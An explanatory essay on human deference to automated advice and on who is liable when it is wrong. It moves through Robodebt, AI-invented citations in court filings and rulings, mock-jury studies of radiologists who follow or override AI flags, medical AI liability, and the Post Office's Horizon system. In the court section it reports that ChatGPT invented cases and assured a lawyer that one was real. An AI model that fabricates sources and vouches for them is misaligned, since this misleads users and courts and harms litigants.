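In Australia, the government removed most of the human checking of welfare debts. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, bases benefits on the income people report each fortnight. For years its staff had compared those reports with annual tax records and investigated differences, often by asking employers for payslips. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, a computer instead spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. If the average was higher than the income she had reported while on benefits, she had to prove that she did not owe money.

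Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other half. The computer would average her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her for the six months she was unemployed. A caseworker who looked at one payslip could have seen the mistake. Under the new process, recipients had to find old payslips themselves, and many either could not or did not understand why they had to.

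The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people before it conceded in court, in November 2019, that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, had warned the head of her department that the scheme was treating people wrongly. Staff could recognise the errors, but stopping each one was no longer part of their job.

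Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, shows what human checks had been catching. It is not evidence of how readily caseworkers defer, because no caseworker had to approve most of the debts. Australian law had not settled what a human check must involve. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) explains that courts there have treated a human mental process as a criterion of a valid decision, which is difficult to reconcile with automated decisions. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, the Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

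### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who rely on language models have cited cases that don't exist, a mistake that is unusually easy to check. A language model produces text that resembles what it learned from, so it can supply a name, court, date and quotation for a case that no court decided. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer with about 30 years' experience filed a brief in 2023 that cited six such cases. He had asked ChatGPT whether one was real, and it answered that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

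The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with AI-invented material. By November 2025 it held more than 500 cases worldwide and was growing by several a day. The count does not give an error rate for lawyers, because many of the cases involve people representing themselves, and nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed or how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and check properly.

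Courts have raised the penalties. A California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were invented. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

An invented citation becomes harder to catch once it passes between people. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, a lawyer used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm. They did not know that AI had produced it, and they put its contents into a brief without checking them. Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle the dispute, found the argument persuasive enough to look up the cases it cited. When he could not find some of them, he ordered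 the firms to pay about $31,000.

Other judges issued rulings without checking the drafts. A trial judge in Georgia signed an order, apparently drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on two cases that did not exist. The state's Court of Appeals set the order aside in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. In July two federal judges withdrew their own rulings. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion with invented quotations, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued an order that named people who were not parties to the case. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's opinion and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for Wingate's order. Both said the drafts had gone out without the usual review.

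In these chambers, the judges relied on staff who had relied on a machine. A judge who would check a chatbot's answer carefully may give less attention to a draft from a clerk whose work is normally good.

### What made deference stronger or weaker

Five conditions might explain why some of these professionals departed from a machine's output more readily than others.

| | Kentucky judges | Allegheny hotline staff | Polish clerks | Lawyers citing cases |
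|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | An officer's account by phone | The call and the county's records | A short interview and a file | Legal databases |
| Time | A few minutes | Enough to read the records | About five minutes | Usually hours or days |
| Rank | Final say on bail | Need approval to decline some cases | Supervisors can question them | Responsible for the filing |
| Feedback on errors | Rearrests, but not needless detention | Results of investigations | Little, with no appeals | Opponents and judges may expose them |
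| Explaining a departure | A few spoken words | A supervisor's approval at high scores | A typed reason, on record | Not required |
| How often they departed | About half of advised releases | About a third of "mandatory" cases | 0.58% of profiles | Unknown |

The departure rates measure different things, and only the Allegheny study compared how often people departed from wrong outputs and from right ones. The four jobs, in two countries, also differ in far more than five ways. A comparison within one workplace is therefore much better evidence than a comparison of Kentucky with Poland.

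Albright's comparison is the strongest of these because the judges, their workload and the scores stayed the same. The judges' decisions changed when the law specified how to use the scores. Explicit advice with official backing therefore increases deference even when it contains no new information. The same would probably happen in a hospital that turned a risk score into an instruction, though doctors answer to different people than judges do.

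The Allegheny study is good evidence that independent information limits the harm from wrong scores, because the same staff responded differently to identical scores when the underlying records differed. But having the information available is not enough, since the lawyers could have checked any citation in a minute or two and did not. Hotline staff start with a caller's account and have to read about the family anyway, while a lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases starts with its answer. The order may matter, as it seemed to for the radiologists who formed their own opinion before looking at the software's result. Nobody has tested this by changing the order for lawyers or hotline staff.

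Lack of time does not produce deference by itself. Kentucky's judges had only minutes, but they departed from the advice about half the time. The Polish clerks had similarly little time, but typing a justification would have used up much of it, whereas a judge needed only a few words. Similarly, in hospitals, radiologists readily changed a bone age, but staff kept most of the organ outlines that would have taken hours to redraw. The work a departure requires probably matters more than the total time available. But having to justify a departure did not stop the Allegheny staff, who needed a supervisor's agreement and still declined a third of the "mandatory" cases. Their supervisors may have been willing to agree.

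The evidence on rank is weaker. Judges outrank clerks, but they also have secure jobs, legal training and a tradition of independence, any of which could explain why they departed more often. High rank did not protect Neals and Wingate from their own staff's mistakes.

None of these studies varied the feedback people received, so its effect is mostly a guess. A Kentucky judge may hear about it when someone she released commits a crime, but she cannot learn whether someone she kept in jail would have returned to court without trouble. This one-sided feedback could have pushed judges back towards money bail after 2011, although habit could have done the same.

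## How malpractice law rewards agreeing with the machine

Like Kentucky's judges, doctors hear about some of their mistakes far more often than others. A patient may sue a radiologist for missing a brain bleed, but a needless second scan usually does too little harm to justify a lawsuit. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a missed bleed is even harder to defend if software had flagged it.

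### What a patient has to prove

Most malpractice claims allege negligence. The patient has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor breached it by falling below the standard of care, and that the breach caused her harm. Duty is rarely in dispute, because a radiologist who agrees to read a scan owes the patient competent work.

Breach is usually the hard part to establish, because a mistake is not always negligent. A radiologist who misses a bleed has breached her duty only if she used less care and skill than competent radiologists ordinarily use. In the United States, a jury often decides this after hearing experts chosen by each side. German courts rely mainly on independent medical experts appointed by the court.

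Jurors find it hard to judge a missed abnormality fairly because they already know it was there. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that lay jurors who can see an abnormality once it is pointed out are reluctant to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI flag points out the abnormality before the patient is harmed, and the hospital may keep a record of the flag.

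### Eight combinations of advice and response

In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analyzed how malpractice law would apply to a doctor advised by AI. In their example, an AI recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose may be standard or unusual, it may be right or wrong for her, and the doctor may follow or reject the advice. If only two doses are possible, a doctor who rejects one gives the other.

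| AI's advice | Doctor's response | If the AI was right | If the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Follows | Patient does well, no liability | Patient harmed, no liability |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Patient harmed, **doctor liable** | Patient does well, no liability |
| Unusual dose | Follows | Patient does well, no liability | Patient harmed, **doctor liable** |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | Patient harmed, no liability | Patient does well, no liability |

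The doctor is probably liable in only two of the eight cases. In both, she gave the unusual dose and it harmed the patient. The AI's advice makes no difference, because courts compare her treatment with what other competent doctors would have done. If the AI correctly recommends the unusual dose, she can reject the advice, harm the patient and still avoid liability.

Price and his colleagues concluded that the safest way to use medical AI was "as a confirmatory tool", according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. On this analysis, the law rewards physicians for agreeing with their profession, and for agreeing with the machine only when it recommends standard care.

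That could change as more doctors use AI. HealthExec reported that Price and his colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before holding doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. US courts often protect a doctor who follows a practice that a respectable minority of the profession still accepts, so older methods would stay legally safe for some time. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* also raises the possibility that failing to use a high-performing AI could become a breach of duty.

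A good average record may not be enough to make a tool the legal standard. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that responsibility should depend on the tool's statistics, whether an institution has validated it, and whether its output can be explained. A tool with better results overall can still have worse results for a minority of patients, and a doctor may be treating one of them.

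The eight combinations fit a choice of dose better than the reading of a scan. There is a standard dose for ovarian cancer, but professional custom can't determine whether a white speck on a particular scan is blood. If a radiologist is sued for dismissing a flag, the jury has to decide whether she looked carefully enough, because she cannot defend herself by saying that she gave the usual treatment.

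### How mock jurors judged unusual treatment

Jurors may not apply the law as professors expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave US adults one of four versions of the chemotherapy case. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability.

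*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. It included German doctors because German courts rely on doctors as expert witnesses.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, later study (1,202) | German doctors (248) | German adults (1,358) |
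|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected an AI's standard advice, as the legal analysis predicts. The analysis also predicts that a doctor who follows harmful unusual advice will do worse than one who rejects it and gives standard care, but neither study found this. In 2020 the jurors slightly preferred the doctor who followed the advice, and in the later study the difference was not statistically significant in any group.

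The patient was always harmed, so the AI was wrong whenever the doctor accepted its advice and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants may have disliked the override itself, or only the rejection of advice that turned out to be correct. Real lawsuits have the same bias, because a doctor who rightly overrides a machine leaves no injured patient to sue her. Juries therefore mostly see overrides that went wrong.

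These experiments also had no comparison group without AI, so they cannot show whether accepting the advice protected the doctor or rejecting it exposed her to more blame.

### When software saw what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues included a version without AI in a 2025 study for the journal *NEJM AI*. They asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist. In one case, with 652 participants, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, with 682, a cancer. Each participant read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many sided with the patient:

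| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, when the AI flagged the bleed that the radiologist had missed, the share of participants siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher than without AI, a statistically significant difference. When the AI missed the bleed too, the share was six points lower than without AI, which could easily be due to chance. Results were similar in the cancer case. The radiologist was therefore judged more harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI but got little protection from agreeing with a wrong one.

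Telling jurors the error rate removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case. When they learned that half the flags were false, 48.8% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the 56.3% who did so in the version without AI. The same information made much less difference in the cancer case.

Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people often think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Learning the error rates corrects that belief and makes jurors more forgiving. This fits the results for false flags. Another explanation is possible when the AI also missed the abnormality, because jurors who learn that only 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal may conclude that the bleed must have been very hard to see.

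A defence lawyer could sometimes give a jury a figure that would help the defence more than the one in the experiment. Del Gaizo and colleagues followed a product used in US teleradiology and found that about four in five of its flags were false. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the experiment, expects such figures to be relevant in court, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026).

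The same team then tested whether it matters how the radiologist works. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. A 50-year-old arrives at hospital with signs of a stroke, and doctors need to rule out a brain bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but makes bleeding worse. The AI flags the scan, but the radiologist sees no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

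Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, and 106 of them (about 75%) sided with the patient. The other 140 read that she had interpreted the scan once without the AI and again after seeing its flag. Of these, 74 (53%) sided with the patient, close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study.

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, with the same result for the patient. Jurors still had a legal reason to treat the versions differently, because negligence depends on how careful she was. However, the experiment changed two things at once. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* acknowledges that jurors may have responded to the second reading or to her forming an opinion before seeing the AI's.

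Reading every scan twice takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes this as a trade-off between efficiency and legal risk that each practice must weigh for itself. It is also not known whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

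### Why she may agree with a flag she doubts

Suppose a radiologist looks again at a flagged scan, still thinks the mark is calcium rather than blood, and puts the chance of a bleed at 1 in 100. That estimate is plausible for a tool like the weaker one in Stockholm, whose flags were correct about 3 times in 100 before any second look. She can sign a report that finds no bleed, or write that she cannot exclude one and recommend another scan.

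These invented figures show how her interests can differ from everyone else's. Recommending the scan takes her a minute, worth $5. A missed bleed has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a claim that costs her the equivalent of $100,000 in money, time and reputation. Each extra scan costs patients and those who pay for their care $1,000, including the wait and any delay in treatment. Finding a bleed she would have missed is worth $50,000 to them on average, because some such bleeds need no treatment. One in 100 cases like this one involves a real bleed.

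| Who bears the cost | 100 extra scans | One missed bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | $500 | $10,000 on average |
| Patients and payers | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Agreeing with every flag costs her $500 and spares her an expected loss of $10,000, but it costs patients and payers $100,000 for a gain of $50,000. It is therefore rational for her to agree, even though she is 99% sure that each flag is false and the extra scans do more harm than good.

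More generally, if *c* is what the extra scan costs her, *q* the chance that a missed bleed leads to a claim and *L* what the claim costs her, she gains by agreeing whenever the chance that the flag is right exceeds

*c* / (*q* × *L*).

Here that is 5 / (0.1 × 100,000), or 1 in 2,000. For patients and payers, the scan is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 1,000 / 50,000, or 1 in 50. Between those two figures, agreeing benefits her but leaves them worse off. Above 1 in 50, it benefits them too. When the first reader saw nothing, the best Stockholm product's flags were right about three times in ten, so they would usually justify a scan.

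The stakes in real claims can be higher than in this example, although insurance usually pays most of the damages. Payments in radiology claims from 2010 to 2025 averaged $344,197, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. A jury in Portland, Oregon, awarded $7.8 million to the family of a woman whose cancer a radiologist had missed two years in a row, according to Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass*, which does not mention AI.

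Deferring to a false flag can also lead to worse harm than an unnecessary scan. In the stroke case, a patient without a bleed needs the clot-dissolving drug quickly, and deferring to the flag may delay it.

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, treats this kind of agreement as a form of defensive medicine. In its example, a doctor thinks treatment A has an 80% chance of being right and treatment B 20%, but chooses B because the AI recommends it. This is a conscious choice, unlike automation bias. The example works only if the 80% already includes the AI's advice. Otherwise, if the AI is usually right, its recommendation should lower the doctor's confidence in A, and choosing B might be good medicine.

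A project funded by the society's foundation also asked a panel of patients about six consultations involving AI. The patients said they would be unsure whom to trust if a doctor disagreed with the AI. They expected the doctor to take the blame for a bad outcome either way, but particularly after rejecting the AI's suggestion. A doctor may therefore agree with the AI to keep a patient's confidence as well as to avoid a lawsuit.

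It is unclear how often doctors agree with software to protect themselves from lawsuits. Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed US radiologists and found that only 18.5% considered their software's false-alarm rate acceptable, yet a third felt legally vulnerable overriding it.

The Moscow radiologists studied by Khoruzhaya and colleagues showed no sign of deferring to the software. If they had agreed every time it flagged a scan, they would have reported a possible bleed in about one healthy patient in eight. But they were free to ignore the software and did not face American juries.

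### The "superhuman" dilemma

A doctor could avoid this problem if she always knew when the AI was right. In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that hospitals and the public increasingly expect this of her. Patil and her colleagues call this a "superhuman" dilemma. Hospitals want doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors, but doctors remain responsible for deciding when to override it.

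Doctors can be blamed whether they follow an AI's advice or ignore it. In Texas McCombs' *Doctors Need Better Guidance on AI*, Patil explains that if a doctor ignores the AI and something goes wrong, people will ask why she did not take its advice. If she follows it and it is wrong, they will still hold her responsible because she is the human being. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) cites research in which people consistently held doctors more liable for bad outcomes involving AI than hospitals, vendors or regulators.

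Patil and her colleagues predict that the pressure will make doctors hesitate and second-guess themselves, leading to burnout and more errors. Patil says the prediction extrapolates from research on decision-making in general. She and her colleagues want hospitals to track where the AI helps and where it fails, share the results with doctors and train them in simulations.

The law requires only competence, but a correct AI flag can make that standard harder to meet in practice. In the Stockholm data, Järlevi and colleagues found eight bleeds that two radiologists had both missed and at least one AI product had detected. The two misses are some evidence that a competent radiologist could miss such a bleed. But the mock-jury results suggest that if the flag had been on the screen, many jurors would still have blamed the radiologist for missing it. They would have been comparing that radiologist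 with one who knew which flags to believe.

### What courts have decided so far

By late November 2026, no published court ruling appeared to have settled whether a doctor was negligent for following or overriding an AI's recommendation. Stanford HAI (2024) described the case law on AI in healthcare as sparse, and there has been little since. Richard Anderson, who heads The Doctors Company, the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, had seen almost no lawsuits involving AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

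The closest cases concern companies. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a court ruled that the developer of software for preventing heart disease owed no duty of care over the interpretation of scans or diagnoses, because its licence left both to the clinic (Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*). *Winters v. OpenAI*, a pending suit, is against the developer of ChatGPT rather than a doctor (ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*).

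Doctors may face legal risk despite the lack of rulings. Lawsuits over new medical technology have often taken years to appear. Berlin's records from Cook County, Illinois, show that the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction. The gap was eight years for CT and four for MRI. Most malpractice claims also settle privately. In the Portland case, the hospital's side offered settlements on condition that the husband not discuss his wife's case, and the public learned what had happened because he refused.

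The mock-jury studies are the best evidence for now, but their percentages are not forecasts of verdicts. Participants read a short summary and answered alone, while real jurors hear opposing experts and lawyers and must reach a verdict together. An expert could explain why the flag looked false, or tell the jury that any competent radiologist would have ordered another scan. The comparisons between versions are more reliable than the percentages because the researchers assigned the versions at random. These comparisons matter even for claims that settle, since both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind.

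On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association resolved to seek laws that would protect doctors from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy would also make vendors liable for defective products. Protecting doctors who override the AI would remove much of the radiologist's reason to order scans she thinks are pointless. It could also protect a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag without checking it, unless the law still required her to look at the flag carefully.

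## Who answers when the advice is wrong

A malpractice claim usually names the doctor, but a developer built the tool that advised her, a regulator cleared it or exempted it from review, and a hospital connected it to its own records. If the advice harms a patient, each of them can argue that someone else should have caught the mistake. In a World Health Organization survey released in November 2025, only four countries in the organisation's European region reported having liability standards for errors by AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*.

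### One wrong dose

Suppose a man in hospital needs enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, for a clot in his leg. Doctors often give it every 12 hours, but a patient with badly failing kidneys should get it only once a day, because the drug builds up in the blood. This man's kidneys have deteriorated since Monday. Because of a fault in the hospital's data feed, its AI tool still has Monday's test result and recommends two injections a day. His doctor accepts the recommendation, and two days later he has a serious bleed.

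The developer's first defence is likely to be its contract. Silvertooth (2026), in *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor*, warns fellow doctors that vendors have already decided which parts of the work are the clinician's responsibility, in agreements that most users probably clicked through. Such terms can protect a company, as they did in *Sampson v. HeartWise*.

US law may offer the developer a second defence. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a company that sells prescription drugs or medical devices generally has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, on the assumption that a trained professional will decide whether the product is suitable. If a court applied the rule to this tool, a line in the manual telling doctors to check recent kidney tests might be enough warning, even if the developer knew that few did.

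A patient can sometimes avoid proving carelessness by suing over a defective product, but only if the software counts as a product. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, explains that standalone software does not count as a product in England and Wales, although the same AI built into a physical device probably would. The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to include software. Even there, a patient faces a model whose code and training data are trade secrets. In the nH Predict lawsuit, UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code.

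### Software that doctors are supposed to be able to check

The regulator may never have examined the tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease, but a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work from ordinary medical information, and must advise a health professional rather than a patient. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. The dosing tool might meet all four conditions, but the brain-bleed detectors fail the first because they analyse scans.

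The FDA updated its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, allowing AI tools that assist doctors to operate with less oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an opinion piece by a doctor who works for a medical AI company, cites software that warns about dangerous drug interactions as a clear example of an exempt tool. The agency had previously preferred that tools give a list of options, but the new guidance also allows a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

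The review condition is easiest to meet when the advice follows a published rule. A doctor can look up the enoxaparin dose for failing kidneys in a minute. But if the screen shows "kidney function: normal" without the test date, she can confirm that the tool applied the right rule and still miss that the result is out of date. With a language model, the reasons shown may not be the ones that produced the advice.

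The condition concerns what the software makes possible rather than what doctors do, so doctors may not really review the advice even when a tool displays everything. A doctor who spent three minutes on each of 40 recommendations a day would need two hours. Even the doctors in Qazi's trial, who had more than 12 minutes per case, did worse when the advice contained errors. Meeting the condition is therefore a poor substitute for testing the tool itself.

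When the FDA does not review a clinical AI tool, hospitals are left to test it themselves, and many do not. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) points out that the Epic sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan, reached hospitals as decision support without FDA clearance. Yet in 2022 the FDA had listed software that sends sepsis alerts as an example of a device it regulates.

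### The hospital, the doctor and the missing screen

The hospital seems the most obvious party to blame for the wrong dose, because its data feed failed. It can reply that any doctor should check a patient's kidney function before prescribing enoxaparin. Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, and a hospital is generally less likely to be liable for a contractor's negligence than for an employee's. But the hospital may have signed an indemnification clause, a promise to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues, and would then pay for the developer's mistakes as well as its own.

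The doctor has the weakest position. Her name is on the order, and mock jurors were reluctant to excuse a radiologist who missed something that software had flagged. Some rules also make her responsible for faults she could hardly detect. The AMA objected to a federal rule that requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day is unlikely to notice that a tool is slightly less accurate for one ethnic group, whereas a developer with records from 100 hospitals could measure it.

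Whether she was negligent over the enoxaparin may depend on whether the screen showed that the kidney test was three days old. If it did, she should have ordered another. If it showed no date, the fault lies more with the developer. But the patient's record may contain only her order, and the developer may have updated the tool since. *AI liability* argues that neither a court nor an internal review can establish what caused the harm without knowing which version of the model ran, what it displayed and how uncertain it was.

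Record-keeping rules may not preserve evidence for long enough. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI for at least six months, according to Cognizant. A patient in Germany normally has at least three years to sue, so a hospital that kept the log only for the minimum period could lawfully delete it before the patient sued.

### What Horizon showed about trusting computer records

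Missing evidence does the most damage when a court assumes the computer was right. From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall at a branch when no money was missing. The Post Office demanded repayment from the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, and prosecuted more than 700 people for theft, fraud or false accounting.

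Prosecutors in England once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament abolished that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, a public body that proposes legal reforms. The commission thought most computer errors were easy to notice or caused by people entering the wrong data. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. A sub-postmaster therefore had to point to a fault in Horizon, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults.

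Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for data that might reveal errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, and did not get all of it. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction. Parliament quashed hundreds of other convictions in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

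The presumption was one of several causes of these convictions. The Post Office also failed to disclose faults it knew about, and it held sub-postmasters to contracts that made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. But the presumption meant that the people with the least access to the evidence had to produce it. A doctor who insists that the screen showed no date could face the same difficulty if the hospital's log contradicts this.

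A medical AI model that is right 95% of the time may be working as designed when it gives wrong advice, whereas Horizon's false shortfalls were malfunctions. Even a justified presumption that the computer was working properly would therefore not be evidence that its recommendation suited the patient.

### Crumple zones, liability sinks and responsibility gaps

Sub-postmasters took the blame for a system they did not control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the position of people like them after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with only limited control over a technology takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

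One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and left the pilots without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The other pushed his control forward, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

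American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane. Regulators had certified the autopilot on the basis that a human would take over, so by their standards it had not failed. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, but she objects to blaming them while ignoring the engineers, managers and regulators who had put them in that position.

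Operators do not always become crumple zones, taking the blame for a machine's failure. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the operators could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had spent months establishing the cause by the time the public heard of the accidents. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose is in a worse position than those operators, because she could have looked up the kidney test.

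Elish writes about public blame and deliberately leaves legal liability aside. Tom Lawton and colleagues argued in 2024 that clinicians could become a "liability sink", bearing the legal cost of AI errors they had little power to prevent. The Medical Protection Society uses the same term in a paper that Phillips describes, which warns that a doctor who follows bad advice becomes the obvious target for a claim. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, who expected to remain responsible for actions they handed over to AI.

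The argument is stronger for blame than for money. State schemes pay most negligence claims against doctors in England's National Health Service, and insurers pay most damages in the United States. A doctor can still lose her reputation, years of her time and possibly her licence.

Elish and Lawton both assume that someone else deserves more of the blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. He started from the common view that we can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its data and experience, so its maker may be unable to predict it and its user unable to control it. If the machine then does harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

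There is no responsibility gap in the enoxaparin case, because the hospital could have monitored its data feed and the developer could have displayed the date of the test. Suppose instead that the feed had worked and the developer had tested the tool well, but the tool failed on a rare combination of illnesses that no competent doctor would have recognised. The patient would then have bled even though everyone had acted reasonably.

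Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replied in 2015 that whether such gaps arise depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. Institutions already assign it by rule. Employers pay for their employees' negligence even when the employers themselves did nothing wrong, and a US fund financed by a tax on vaccines compensates people with certain vaccine injuries without asking who was at fault. A legislature could do the same for medical AI. Compensation would pay for the patient's care but would not give his family someone to blame, so Johnson's reply is more convincing about money than about guilt. A company that did have control can benefit from talk of a gap, so it makes sense to look for carelessness before concluding that there is one.

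### Three proposals for assigning responsibility

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, reports that it assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A second AMA framework, published on 29 October, divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. On these principles, the hospital and the developer would bear most of the liability for the wrong enoxaparin dose, unless the doctor had ignored a visible date.

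The AMA's November policy goes further by making vendors, rather than physicians, liable for defective products. Вести.ru's *В США медики требуют защитить их от судебных исков за ошибки ИИ*, a Russian summary of an Axios story, adds that the association would hold institutions liable if they require staff to use such systems. That is fair, because a doctor who must use a tool has less control over the risk.

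The word "defective" could leave many patients without compensation. A vendor that discloses a 5% error rate can argue that one wrong answer in 20 is how the product normally performs. If the doctor also behaved reasonably, or the law protects her, nobody pays. The AMA represents doctors, so its policy is unsurprisingly clearer about when they should be protected than about this kind of case. Vendors can also object that they do not control how a hospital connects or uses their software.

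A liable vendor may be unable to pay, particularly if it is a start-up. Legislators could require vendors to carry insurance, as most US states do with drivers. The insurance would pay injured patients, and insurers could charge more for tools that cause more harm. But insurers need a history of claims to set a price, and medical AI has produced very few claims.

Many insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that in January 2026 a body that drafts standard policy wording published exclusions for injuries arising from generative AI, and that many leading insurers have filed to adopt them. One insurer, Berkley, has an "absolute" exclusion for any claim connected with AI. If vendors were required to carry insurance but could not get it, only those rich enough to bear the risk themselves could stay in the market.

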